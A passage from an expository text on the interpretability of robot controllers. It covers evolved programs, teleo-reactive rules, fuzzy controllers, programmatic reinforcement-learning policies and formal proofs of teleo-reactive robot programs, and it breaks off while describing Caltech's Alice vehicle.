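In 1994 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, used genetic programming to evolve controllers that steered a simulated vehicle along a corridor. He reduced one successful program by hand to a formula that compares how close the walls are on the left and right. In outline, such a formula is:

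turn to the left = k × (right proximity − left proximity)

Suppose proximity is 1 divided by the distance in metres, and k is 10°. If the left wall is 1 metre away and the right wall 2 metres, the result is 10° × (0.5 − 1) = −5°, so the vehicle turns 5° to the right, away from the nearer wall. In the middle of the corridor the two proximities are equal, so it drives straight. Where the corridor bends left, the right wall gets closer in front of the vehicle, so sensors that point diagonally forwards make it turn left. Anyone who understands this formula can predict roughly what the vehicle will do in most corridors.

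Another of Reynolds's programs was equally successful but still had 33 elements (functions and terminals) after simplification. A third had 34 elements, but 24 of them were introns, code that has no effect on what the program does.

The small language from the earlier crossover example shows how an intron can arise:

```
(if-close left (if-close right forward))
```

The program reaches the second test only when nothing is near, so that test always leads to "forward", and "right" never runs. A reader can spot this in a program of five elements, but much less easily in a long program where the two tests are far apart.

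Introns accumulate partly because they protect a program's offspring. Late in a search, most changes to a good program make it worse. If the 24 inactive elements in Reynolds's program were all of the kind that never runs, a random crossover cut would hit one of them 71% of the time and leave the behaviour unchanged. In a version with only the 10 active elements, every cut would change an active one. The program with introns would therefore have more offspring that steer as well as it does, and these would inherit the introns.

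Programs also grow because there are usually far more long programs than short ones that produce any given behaviour. Unless the fitness function penalizes length, a search among equally good programs tends to drift towards the long ones.

Some clutter affects a program's output, so it isn't an intron. The cos(x − x) in Koza's polynomial equals 1, which the formula needed, so deleting it would have changed the answer.

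One way to find introns is to delete each element in turn and run the program again. This takes 34 runs for a 34-element program, but two elements may be able to substitute for each other, in which case deleting only one has no apparent effect. Testing every pair takes another 561 runs, or 46,360 for Koza and Rice's 305-element box pusher. Even then, the tests cover only the situations the experimenter has tried, and a branch that never runs in one corridor may run in another.

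Reynolds interpreted the program himself, by removing the clutter and recognizing that what was left compared the two walls. It surely helped that he already knew what following a corridor requires. The search scored only how well the vehicle drove, so it didn't favor the formula over the 33-element program. His result is good evidence that evolution can find a controller with a simple explanation, but not that a typical evolved controller has one.

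Researchers still pick out readable programs in this way. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that model how people and language models play a repeated game. The researchers interpreted the simplest programs that fitted the data well, rather than the best-fitting ones. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, a score that rises with the number and variety of a program's operations and variables. They treat these programs as hypotheses about the players, whereas a robot's program controls the robot. This makes a robot's program easier to interpret in one respect, but only if the reader studies the program that is running and not a simpler related one.

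### Teleo-reactive programs that work despite their bugs

Nilsson described teleo-reactive programs as "intuitive and easy to write". His main reason was that programmers need only find suitable conditions to test, and don't have to write interrupts. He did not test whether programmers worked faster or made fewer errors in his language than in another.

He also reported that these programs sometimes work rather well before they are fully debugged, because they are built to cope with an uncertain world. The remaining errors may do no harm until somebody uses the program in a larger one, which is then harder to debug.

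Suppose the "rotate" action in *goto* always turns the robot left because of a mistake. A robot that should turn 10° right turns 350° left instead, then drives to its goal. An observer might notice that the robot is slow, but it always arrives. Another programmer then writes a program for following a person, which calls *goto* with the person's position as the destination. If the person keeps drifting to the right, the robot has to make almost a full turn for every small correction, and it may spend most of its time spinning. The new program contains no error, so its author could read it many times without finding the cause.

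Continuous feedback lets the robot recover when somebody pushes it, but it also compensates for the programmer's mistakes, so a successful run is weaker evidence that the program is right.

A program can also be easy to read and still be dangerous. Morales Illán gives an example of a drone that has to return to its starting point and land. In slightly simplified form, two of its parts are:

```
return
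  over the starting point    → land
  height within limits       → follow GPS
  height outside limits      → correct height

land
  on the ground              → nil
  height above upper limit   → go down
```

The program fails even though every line looks sensible. When the drone arrives over its starting point at a normal height, the first rule calls *land*, but neither condition in *land* is true. The drone does nothing and falls to the ground. The last condition in *land* should have been T, so that the drone keeps descending until it touches down.

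In Nilsson's terms, *land* is not complete, and a reader who knows to look for a final T can find the fault in seconds. Someone who only checks whether each rule makes sense by itself will probably miss it. The order of the rules also matters, so to work out when the sixth rule will run, a reader has to keep the five conditions above it in mind.

### Removing redundant rules

Some of this work can be left to software. In *Simplification of teleo-reactive sequences*, Mousavi and Broda (2003) presented an algorithm that looks for a smaller list of rules with exactly the same meaning. It also works on decision lists, the closely related format that Rivest had studied. An invented example shows what there may be to remove:

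```
obstacle ahead                         → rotate
obstacle ahead and goal visible        → stop
goal visible and no obstacle ahead     → move
battery full                           → rotate
T                                      → rotate
```

The second rule can never run, because the first one always applies when there is an obstacle ahead. The third rule doesn't need to mention obstacles, for the same reason. The fourth is unnecessary because the last rule has the same action. Three rules are enough:

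```
obstacle ahead     → rotate
goal visible       → move
T                  → rotate
```

Morales Illán writes that Mousavi and Broda reported how much their algorithm shortened the programs in several case studies, and that the results were very positive. The shorter programs also need less storage and run faster.

Evolved teleo-reactive programs could benefit most, since nobody chose their rules for clarity. In a program that a person wrote, a redundant rule may indicate a mistake. Whoever wrote the "stop" rule above presumably expected the robot to stop. The shorter program preserves the robot's behaviour, including the failure to stop, so the programmer should check what the algorithm removed before accepting the result.

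### Experiments with students and developers

Morales Illán and three colleagues ran the most careful comprehension experiments related to teleo-reactive programs. They wanted a diagram notation that let engineers state what a robot should do before anyone wrote its rules. Their first experiment compared two established notations, KAOS and i*, which both break a system's goals into smaller goals and tasks.

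The participants were 38 engineering students, who had about 15 minutes of instruction. Each student answered true-or-false questions about two robots, one that collected tins and one that played as a football defender. One group used KAOS for the first robot and i* for the second, and the other group did the reverse. The researchers excluded six students under rules set in advance, for instance for previous experience with such notations.

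The remaining 32 students answered 65% of the questions correctly with KAOS and 70% with i*. The p-value was 0.100, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the notations were equally clear. This is weak evidence in favour of i*. Both scores are fairly low, since guessing would give about 50%.

Some of the hardest questions were about priority, which both notations showed only by placing more important items further to the right. The researchers therefore extended i* to create TRiStar, which marks the priority on each link and attaches conditions to links to show which rule each condition belongs to. They compared TRiStar with i* in three more groups, using a delivery drone and a football robot. This time the participants had to fill in missing parts of teleo-reactive programs to match the diagrams.

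| Group | People | Correct with i* | Correct with TRiStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation students | 31 | 76% | 84% |
| Telecommunications students | 25 | 70% | 82% |
| Professional developers | 13 | 89% | 96% |

TRiStar did better in every group. Across all 69 people, the difference was about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 14. People also worked faster with it, scoring about 19% of the available marks per minute, compared with 12% for i*. Forty-five people said TRiStar was easier to understand, and fewer than 15 said i* was.

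The question with the most wrong answers was about a rule in the drone example whose condition is always true. Nobody who used the i* diagram answered it correctly. Without this kind of rule, the drone falls, so the mistake concerns the drone's behaviour as well as the notation.

These results are good evidence that showing priority explicitly helps people, although the researchers were testing a notation they had designed. They are not evidence that teleo-reactive programs are easier to understand than other programs, because both experiments compared requirements notations with each other, not teleo-reactive code with code in another language. The participants also had to match a diagram to a text, not predict how a robot would move. Morales Illán and his colleagues left for future work a comparison with writing teleo-reactive programs directly. They mention that most of the professional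 developers preferred diagrams to reading the rules, which counts slightly against Nilsson's description of the rules as intuitive.

### Why reading the modules of a subsumption program is not enough

A reader who knows which conditions are true can find the one action that a teleo-reactive program is running, but a subsumption program has no single running action to find because many modules run at once.

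None of the modules in Brooks's walking robot Genghis contains an instruction to move the body forward. A reader has to infer the forward motion from the combined movements of the legs and the grip of the feet on the ground, and that grip isn't part of the program. On ice, the same program might only make the feet slide.

Timing makes these programs even harder to predict. When each override lasts two clock ticks, a higher layer that sends a message every two ticks stays in control. If it sends one every three ticks, the lower layer's commands get through a third of the time, and the robot may jerk between two directions. Nothing in the lower module's code would reveal this, and to predict it from the higher module's code, a reader would also need to know how quickly that module's inputs arrive.

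The individual modules can still be very simple. A module that makes a leg lift higher after it meets an obstacle needs little explanation. The connections between modules are the difficult part, and Hartley and Pipitone thought they were also where subsumption was least modular.

Brooks found his robots fairly easy to debug by watching them. This can work very well when a robot is small, slow and close at hand. But it is a different skill from predicting a robot's behaviour by reading its program, and it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know what the robot will do before switching it on.

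### Measuring readability today

Current research on programmatic policies has better tools for measuring readability, though many studies still don't involve readers. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure two aspects of "simulatability", the ease with which a person can follow a policy. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate how hard it is to work out a single action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy.

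Researchers trained about 40,000 small policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks, to imitate large neural networks. A library can hide a large calculation behind a single command, so before scoring the policies, they rewrote each one as plain Python with every operation written out. Without this step, policies of very different sizes had almost the same scores.

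Trees looked easier to understand than neural networks when the researchers measured the time per action, but a neural network with a similar number of parameters could be shorter to read. For example, choosing an action with a balanced tree of 127 tests takes only 7 tests, but understanding the whole policy requires reading all 127.

One of their examples is a policy for a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score:

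| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Coast | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 |

Near the bottom of the valley, x is about −0.5. If the car is moving right at 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. In both cases the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which makes the swings bigger. A reader can work out each action with a calculator but has to discover the strategy, much as Reynolds did with his corridor program.

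Kohler and colleagues note that their measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models based on equations. But a computer's running time does not depend on whether the names in a program mean anything to the reader. The method also needs more work before it can handle programs with loops, because the length of the written-out version changes with the situation. Nilsson's *amble* would raise the same problem, since the number of times it calls itself depends on the obstacles.

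In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) show people a game state and a policy and ask which action the agent would take. This is close to the test that the early schools omitted. In a separate task, people watch clips of the original policy and its simplified version and rate how much they trust each. Separating the two tasks is sensible, since people may trust a policy they can't predict.

For games such as Ms. Pac-Man, however, the simplified policies test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, rather than conditions like "a ghost is near". A reader can follow a decision tree over these numbers without learning what it responds to. Qian and colleagues use a language model to explain the policies in ordinary English. Shakey's "the door is open" and Nilsson's "facing the bar" needed no such translation, because people had chosen these conditions and built the perception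 software to detect them.

Other recent work relies on less direct evidence. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures interpretability by the number of leaves in a tree and acknowledges that only user studies can confirm the benefit. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) cites earlier papers for the claim that programs are more interpretable than neural networks, and leaves user studies to future work. One of its rules adds up five weighted quantities and chooses a particular scheduling method if the total is above zero. The researchers can explain the rule, but they already know what the abbreviations stand for and why the weights might make sense.

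### Readable, predictable or safe to edit

The early evidence best supports the claim that the program text was readable, at least for short programs whose conditions people had named, such as Shakey's door table, *goto* and Boss's rules for a four-way stop. Readable rules also helped people diagnose failures. Investigators of the MIT–Cornell collision traced it to particular rules and thresholds, although they needed the cars' recorded data to find out which ones had applied.

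There is much less evidence that people could predict what these programs would do. A reader can predict what *goto* will do on an open floor, or what Reynolds's formula will do in a corridor. The drone program is almost as short, but its fault is easy to miss. To predict what a subsumption program will do, the reader has to simulate many modules and the robot's body together.

The evidence is weakest for safe editing. Suppose somebody corrects the drone program and then adds a sensible precaution to *land*, just above the last rule:

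```
land
  on the ground      → nil
  wind is strong     → hover
  T                  → go down
```

In a steady wind, the drone now hovers until its battery runs out, because the new line, though clear, stops the rule below it from running. Stanford's Junior had a similar problem on a real road, when changing one threshold stopped it hesitating at junctions but also made it pull out in front of another car.

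## What readability cost in performance

A readable controller may drive worse than an unreadable one, because a short program can distinguish fewer situations. Researchers in fuzzy control studied this tradeoff earlier and more systematically than those in the other schools. A fuzzy controller can become harder to read when it gains rules or when its labels lose their ordinary meaning.

### How the rules multiply

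The simplest way to cover every situation is to write one rule for each combination of labels. With five labels per input, such as "very near", "near", "medium", "far" and "very far", a controller with k inputs needs 5ᵏ rules:

| Inputs | Rules | Reading time at ten seconds per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 625 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 8 | 390,625 | 45 days without a break |

Using Flakey's 12 sonars directly as inputs would have required 244 million rules. Designers avoid this by combining sensors into a few inputs, such as the distance to the nearest object on the right, and by giving the less important inputs fewer labels.

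Designers can also divide the controller into behaviours, as SRI's team did. Two behaviours with four inputs each need 1,250 rules in total, compared with 390,625 for one behaviour with all eight inputs. But no rule can then test inputs from both behaviours together, so the controller has to handle such cases when it blends the two behaviours' outputs.

### When "near" stops meaning near

Suppose a designer defines "near", "medium" and "far" as triangles that peak at 0, 1 and 2 metres, each falling to zero at the neighbouring peaks. An obstacle at 0.25 metres is then near to degree 0.75 and medium to degree 0.25, which is roughly what a reader would expect.

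A search program now adjusts the triangles to improve the robot's driving. It might move the peak of "near" to 1.2 metres and the peak of "medium" to 0.8, and make both triangles fall to zero half a metre from their peaks. An obstacle at 1.2 metres is then fully "near", while one at 0.8 metres is "near" only to degree 0.2. An obstacle at 0.2 metres is neither "near" nor "medium". The robot may still drive well if nothing came that close during training, but anyone who gives the words their ordinary meanings will misunderstand the rules.

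Some methods give each rule its own version of every label. "Near" might then mean under 40 centimetres in one rule and under 90 in another, so the reader has to look up a separate curve for every condition.

### Measuring complexity and meaning

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, organize the proposed measures of interpretability along these lines. They separate complexity from meaning, and apply each to both the rules and the labels:

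| | Rules | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules; number of conditions | Number of labels; number of inputs |
| Meaning | Whether rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions; how many rules apply at once | Whether the labels are distinct and cover every reading |

They consider the total number of conditions a more complete measure than the number of rules. Twenty rules contain 40 conditions if each has two, but 160 if each has eight.

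*Coverage* requires every possible reading to belong to at least one label, and *distinguishability* requires each label to have a clear meaning of its own. *Normalization* requires each label to fit at least one reading completely. *Complementarity* requires a reading's degrees of membership across all labels to add up to about 1.

The altered labels in the example fail on coverage because no label describes an obstacle at 0.2 metres. A search could repair that gap and still leave "near" further away than "medium", so a designer also has to check that the labels are in the right order. Another option is to measure how far the search has moved each label from the designer's original definition, which Gacto and colleagues call a relative measure.

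Most of the studies they reviewed measured complexity. They found no widely accepted measures of meaning, so a paper could report that a controller had become more interpretable because it had fewer rules, even if its labels made less sense.

### A readable wall follower

One way to protect the labels' meaning is to keep them fixed during the search. Mucientes and Casillas (2007), in *Quick Design of Fuzzy Controllers With Good Interpretability in Mobile Robotics*, defined the labels as evenly spaced triangles and searched only for the rules.

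Their main task was to follow a wall on the robot's right, staying 51 centimetres from it and moving at up to 61 centimetres per second. The controller had four inputs: the distance to the right wall, the ratio between the distances to the two walls, the robot's speed, and its angle to the wall. It set the robot's acceleration and rate of turn.

The method worked as follows:

1. The software combined evenly spaced values of the inputs into 5,070 situations.
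2. In each situation it tried every available action, using simple equations of motion. It kept the action that brought the robot closest to the ideal state, which was travelling parallel to the wall at the right distance and full speed. Errors in distance had a weight of 100, errors in speed 10, and errors in angle 1.
3. These actions gave it a short list of possible conclusions for each combination of labels.
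4. A search chose one conclusion for each combination, or no rule at all, and looked for the set of rules that worked best together. A penalty discouraged large sets.

This took 4 minutes 5 seconds and produced 52 rules. Mucientes and Casillas tested them in six simulated environments that the search had not used, with ten runs in each. They compared the result with a controller from an earlier genetic algorithm, which gave every rule its own labels:

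| | Shared labels | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 52 | 46 |
| Training situations | 5,070 | 23,085 |
| Learning time | About 4 minutes | About 8 hours |
| Average speed | 9% to 36% higher | |
| Changes of speed | Larger | Smaller |

The controller with shared labels was faster in all six environments. It also kept a better distance from the wall in five of them, slightly better in four and clearly better in one, though the other controller drove more smoothly.

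The two controllers came from different searches, so this result does not show that readability improved the driving. When Mucientes and Casillas gave the older method the same 5,070 situations, it produced too few rules to complete any circuit. Their experiment shows that readable rules can outperform unreadable ones when a better search produces them.

They tested more directly how brevity affected performance by running their own search with a larger penalty, which reduced the controller to 40 rules. The robot became much slower in three environments and kept a worse distance in four. In some situations no rule applied, so the robot kept the same speed and direction.

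Even a controller with 52 rules has 208 conditions to read when each rule has four. Mucientes and Casillas sorted the rules into eight groups by the distances to the walls and explained each group in a few sentences. For example, when both walls are very close, the robot slows down and turns parallel to them. These short explanations suggest that the rules are readable, but Mucientes and Casillas did not test whether anyone else could follow them. A second controller, for following a moving object, needed 83 rules.

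### Four kinds of rules on a real robot

All of those tests took place in simulation. In a later study, Mucientes, Alcalá-Fdez and colleagues (2010), in *A case study for learning behaviors in mobile robotics*, ran four kinds of fuzzy controller on a Pioneer II AT, a four-wheeled robot with a laser scanner. They rated the interpretability of each kind themselves:

- *Plain* rules share fixed labels, as in the 2007 study ("excellent").
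- *Weighted* rules also have a number from 0 to 1 that sets each rule's influence ("good").
- *Hierarchical* rules have weights too, and use finer labels where the coarse ones work badly ("fair").
- *Separate* rules each have their own labels and end in formulas, as in Takagi and Sugeno's method ("poor").

The robot followed the walls of a 28-metre route for three laps. Its target distance was 50 centimetres and its maximum speed was 60 centimetres per second. Mucientes and colleagues calculated the error as

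0.9 × |average distance − 50| + 0.1 × |average speed − 60|.

| Kind | Rules | Average distance (cm) | Average speed (cm/s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| Weighted | 81 | 50.0 | 26.4 | 3.4 |
| Hierarchical | 76 | 46.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| Separate | 120 | 46.7 | 27.0 | 6.2 |

The controllers worked on the robot without further tuning. The most readable controller had the largest error, but the least readable did not have the smallest. Adding one number to each rule seems to have helped more than giving up shared labels, which is encouraging because a weighted rule is still fairly easy to understand. Rules without shared labels take much more work to read. With 120 rules and four inputs, a reader may have to check 480 curves, whereas the plain controller's inputs have only 13 labels in total.

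Three laps with one controller of each kind are limited evidence. The error formula uses the average distance, so a robot that spent half a lap at 30 centimetres and half at 70 would get a perfect score for distance. Mucientes and colleagues acknowledge that watching the robot move is the only way to evaluate a controller properly.

### Reading a frontier

A designer who wants few rules and a small error can combine the two goals in one score by adding a penalty for each rule, but must first decide how much reduction in error justifies an extra rule. Multi-objective search keeps the scores separate. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The search discards dominated controllers and breeds new ones from the rest. It ends with a frontier, a set of controllers in which a smaller error always comes with more rules. The designer then chooses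 from this set.

Mucientes and colleagues ran separate searches with different penalties, but their results can still illustrate a frontier. They tested 24 controllers that followed a moving object along five simulated tracks. The error was mostly the distance in centimetres between the robot and its target position. If we average each controller's error over the five tracks, only three controllers remain undominated:

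| Kind | Rules | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 94 | 21.7 |
| Weighted | 104 | 21.0 |
| Separate | 175 | 16.9 |

Increasing the number of rules from 94 to 104 reduced the error by only about 3%. Increasing it from 104 to 175 reduced the error by 19%, but the designer also had to give up shared labels. The best plain controller had 108 rules and an error of 22.4, about a third higher than the lowest error in the table.

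Extra complexity did not guarantee better driving. The other five controllers with separate labels had between 164 and 185 rules, but four of them had larger errors than the weighted controller, which had 104 rules.

The shape of a frontier also depends on how the designer measures interpretability. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2011) describes searches that used two measures on classification problems. One was the average number of rules that apply at once, and the other was based on the logical properties of the rules. Reducing the first measure also reduced the second, but the reverse was not reliably true.

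### Whether the measures agree with people

In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) used a web poll to evaluate the most common interpretability measures. The answers varied enormously, although some groups of users had similar preferences. Alonso and colleagues concluded that a single numerical index would not be widely accepted, and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user. A follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, proposed a framework for building such an adaptable index.

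If people disagree about which of two controllers is easier to understand, no fixed formula can match all their judgements. The number of rules is still a useful measure of how much there is to read, but a frontier based on it may not suit an engineer who would rather read 80 simple rules than 40 complicated ones.

José Alonso and Luis Magdalena later edited *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011). Its introduction warns that fuzzy logic alone does not make a system interpretable, and that a carelessly designed fuzzy system can become a black box.

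### Was the trade-off partly a result of poor design?

A readable controller may perform badly because its designer chose unsuitable inputs or labels, or because the search missed a better set of rules. The 2010 wall-following results provide some evidence for both.

Mucientes and colleagues tried two sets of labels. One had three labels for the robot's angle to the wall, and the other had five but used fewer labels for some other inputs. With plain rules and otherwise identical settings, the errors in three simulated environments were:

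| Environment | Three angle labels, 88 rules | Five angle labels, 64 rules |
|---|---|---|
| "wsc8a" | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| "gfs" | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| "rooms" | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The controller with five angle labels had fewer rules and a smaller error in every environment. Mucientes and colleagues explain that keeping the right distance depends heavily on measuring the angle precisely. The plain controller tested on the real robot was the one with 88 rules, so that test may have exaggerated how much performance is lost by using plain rules.

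The results of the search also varied widely. Two plain controllers had the same labels, the same training situations and 63 rules each, and differed only in the penalty for extra rules. Their average errors over the three environments were 3.1 and 5.1, a larger gap than many of those between the four kinds of controller.

The best controllers of each kind performed almost equally well in these environments. The best plain controller had 64 rules and an average error of 3.06, while the best with separate labels had 150 rules and an average error of 3.12. Each was chosen as the best of 24 using the same tests, so both errors are probably slightly too low. Still, these results give no reason to think that following a wall requires unreadable rules.

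The plain rules did clearly worse at following a moving object, which is better evidence for a real trade-off. But Mucientes and colleagues used only one set of labels for that task, so a better set might have reduced the difference.

Choosing inputs is harder to automate. In the 2007 study, the designers came up with the ratio of the two wall distances, which they considered more relevant than the left-hand distance alone. Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín (2014), in *Learning Fuzzy Controllers in Mobile Robotics with Embedded Preprocessing*, note that designers usually turn sensor data into meaningful variables before learning starts. Their own method makes this step part of the learning.

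### A cost that the score can hide

A readable controller can also match an unreadable one's score but move the machine worse. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, then trained a shallow decision tree to imitate it. Such imitation is common. Saulières's survey lists 34 works that train a readable substitute for another policy, 17 of which use decision trees.

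With a specially designed input, the tree performed as well as the network. But the network could vary its force continuously, whereas the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed forces, and the pendulum settled into a repeating oscillation. Such switching could wear out the motor on a real machine, although the score did not reflect this.

Fuzzy rules reduce this performance loss because they blend their outputs. A tree with 16 leaves can produce only 16 different commands, while 16 fuzzy rules can also produce any command in between.

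### Depth limits and fuzzy policies in 2026

Current work on programmatic policies often sets a simple limit on program complexity. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier limit programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand. Their programs assign jobs to factory machines by choosing among five standard scheduling rules. A program of depth four makes at most four tests before each choice and contains at most 15 tests in total.

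They also derive a limit on how much performance the best program of depth d can lose compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ (L_V + L_Q)/(1 − γ) × cᵈ.

L_V and L_Q measure how sharply the value of a situation or action can change between similar situations, and γ is the discount on later rewards. c, between 0 and 1, measures how much each test narrows down the situation. If c is 0.5, increasing the depth from four to eight divides the limit by 16 but raises the maximum number of tests from 15 to 255.

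That value of c is optimistic for a program with five inputs, like theirs. Halving the range of all five inputs takes about five tests, so c is closer to 0.87 on average. Four tests then reduce the limit by only 43%, and dividing it by 16 would take a depth of about 20, or roughly a million tests in total. The number of fuzzy rules grows in the same way. This is the worst case, however, and a particular task may need far fewer tests.

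The programs performed well despite the depth limit. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, their schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known, compared with 7.1% for a neural network that chose among the same five rules. More powerful neural schedulers, which do not have to use these rules, did better on most of the smaller problems. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, for example, the best of them produced schedules 6.5% longer than the best known, compared with 9.1% for the programs. The depth limit and the restriction to five rules may each explain part of that difference.

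A depth limit controls only complexity. A program with 15 tests, each with five weights and a constant, can contain 90 adjustable numbers. In Gacto and colleagues' terms, such a program could score well on the number of rules and still have conditions that are hard to interpret.

*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) describes a more recent fuzzy policy. Its rules have ordinary fuzzy labels and weights, much like the Pioneer's, but they determine the probability of each action instead of a single command. A number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. In a simplified version, suppose the rules give "turn left" a support of 0.6 and "go straight" 0.4, and each action's probability is proportional to e^(support/temperature). At a temperature of 0.1, the robot turns left 88% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it turns left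 55% of the time, so even someone who understands every rule can predict its next move only slightly better than chance.

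## Whether a guarantee about the program held for the robot

At the end of his 1994 paper, Nilsson listed as an open problem what it could mean to prove a T-R program correct. He answered that any proof has to assume something about the environment, because no program could reach its goal in a sufficiently hostile one. But he said that a checker with a model of each action's effects could at least test whether a program has the regression property and list the rules that violate it.

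Such a checker would work through the program rule by rule. For "on the midline and facing the bar → move", it would look up the effect of "move" and confirm that the robot ends up close enough to grab the bar, as a higher rule requires. It would flag the tower-building rule that switches itself off, and rules in most of the evolved block-stacking programs. It could not find a mistake in its own model of the actions. If the gripper in the model always holds what it grabs, the bar program passes the check even if the real bar is too slippery to hold.

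### Describing a program over time

Ian Hayes of the University of Queensland addressed the problem in a 2008 paper on reasoning about T-R programs as real-time systems. Dongol, Hayes and Robinson developed the approach further in *Reasoning about Goal-Directed Real-Time Teleo-Reactive Programs* (2014).

Dongol and colleagues describe a T-R program's behavior over intervals of time, whereas proofs about software often treat a program as a series of instantaneous steps from one state to the next. Such steps suit T-R programs badly because an action like "rotate" has no fixed end. In Dongol and colleagues' logic, "rotate" means that the robot's heading changes at a constant rate κ throughout an interval, while its position and gripper stay the same.

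The logic defines a program's meaning one rule at a time, starting with the first. If the first rule is c → M and the rest of the list is S, the logic divides an interval at every moment when c changes between true and false. The robot behaves as M specifies in the pieces where c is true, and as S specifies in the others. S is then interpreted in the same way. If no condition in the list is true, the logic permits any behaviour, so nobody could have proved that the drone program with the incomplete landing routine was safe.

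A claim about a program P has the form

{r} P {q}.

It means that if the environment satisfies the "rely" condition r while the robot runs P, then the "guarantee" q holds. The temporal-logic specifications of Kress-Gazit's group divide a task in much the same way.

### A robot that clears cans

The example in the paper is a robot that has to move a can from a table to a depot. With its subprograms written out as a single list, the program is:

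```
can in depot, and robot away from depot or gripper open  → nil
can in depot                                             → open gripper
holding a can, and depot in view                         → forward
holding a can                                            → rotate
touching a can                                           → close gripper
can in view, and gripper open                            → forward
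can in view                                              → open gripper
T                                                        → rotate
```

Dongol and colleagues wanted to prove that if there is a can on the table at the start, the robot reaches its goal within some time L. Their main theorem breaks such a proof into smaller ones. To show that a program with first rule c → M and remaining rules S reaches its goal within L₁ + L₂, it is enough to show that:

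1. S makes c true, or reaches the goal directly, within L₁.
2. M reaches the goal within L₂ if c stays true.
3. c does stay true while M runs, until the robot reaches the goal.

The second part is Nilsson's regression property with a time limit. The third rules out the mistake in the tower-building program. A short Prolog program applied the theorem repeatedly to reduce the whole task to 13 claims about single actions. People still had to prove these claims and work out which assumptions the proofs needed.

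One of the 13 is that rotating brings a can into view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the depot is empty and the robot has no can in its gripper or in view. The last rule applies, so the robot turns on the spot at rate κ.
2. Assume that at least one can on the table stays where it is. It then lies in a fixed direction from the robot.
3. Within 2π/κ seconds the robot faces every direction, including that one.
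4. In the model, a can is in view exactly when the robot faces it. The condition "can in view" therefore becomes true within that time.

The assumption in step 2 took three attempts. The first version was that there is always a stationary can on the table, which is false if the table is empty. The second required a stationary can whenever there were any cans, but this would rule out the robot carrying away the last one. The final version required a stationary can only while the robot had none in view.

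The limit L is the total time for two searches, two drives and three gripper movements. If a full turn takes 10 seconds, crossing the table takes 6 and moving the gripper takes 2, then L = 2 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 38 seconds.

### What the 38 seconds depend on

The complete rely condition also requires that the sensors are accurate and have no delay, that a can in view doesn't move until the robot holds it, that the robot never loses its grip, and that the depot stays put. It therefore rules out interference with any can the robot sees or holds, which is a little awkward because handling interference is the main reason for using a T-R program.

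The program chooses each action from present conditions alone, so the proof can be applied afresh after a disturbance. If somebody takes the can out of the gripper, puts it back on the table and then leaves the robot alone, the robot needs at most another 38 seconds. This guarantee is more exact than Nilsson's claim that setbacks merely delay the goal, and much narrower than the statement, in a 2012 paper reprinted by Morales Illán, that T-R programs "inherently recover from errors and unexpected events".

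A small sensor delay can make the robot exceed the time limit. Suppose the camera detects a can only within 3° of straight ahead, and its readings arrive 0.2 seconds late. The robot turns at 36° per second, so it turns another 7.2° before it reacts. By then the can is 4.2° to one side and out of view. The robot drives forward for about a sixth of a second, until the program receives a reading without the can, and then makes another full turn. At half a metre per second, it moves about 8 centimetres closer per turn, so it needs about four minutes to reach a can two metres away. The proof is still valid, but the delay makes one of its assumptions false.

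Dongol and colleagues acknowledge that their example is idealized. The robot, for instance, reaches full speed instantly and drives perfectly straight. They had worked on a version of the logic in which the program samples its sensors at intervals. Their early experiments with it suggested that progress would be difficult to prove, because the observed state differs from the actual one.

*Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs* sorts such assumptions into kinds, which makes them easier to inspect. For a robot searching for a bottle, an action assumption links the "turn" command to the robot's real speed of rotation and can include a tolerance of, say, 10% for slipping wheels. A physical assumption links the rotation to the robot facing a bottle, and a sensor assumption links the bottle's presence to the camera's report.

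The proof that turning brings a bottle into view is then short, mainly because the physical assumption contains most of the conclusion. The assumption is that if the robot keeps turning until a bottle is in front of it, there will eventually be one. Even if the table is empty, the assumption is that somebody will put a bottle on it. The proof gives no limit on how long this will take.

### How Alice failed

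Alice, Caltech's car for the 2007 Urban Challenge, shows what can happen when such assumptions stay informal. It was a Ford van with 25 processors running 48 programs. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, report that a team of 50 worked on it for 15 months and that it drove itself for more than 480 kilometres in tests. At the qualifying event it completed two of three tasks. During the third, which required left turns into traffic, it left its planned path, stuttered in the middle of a busy junction and nearly caused a collision, which led to its disqualification.

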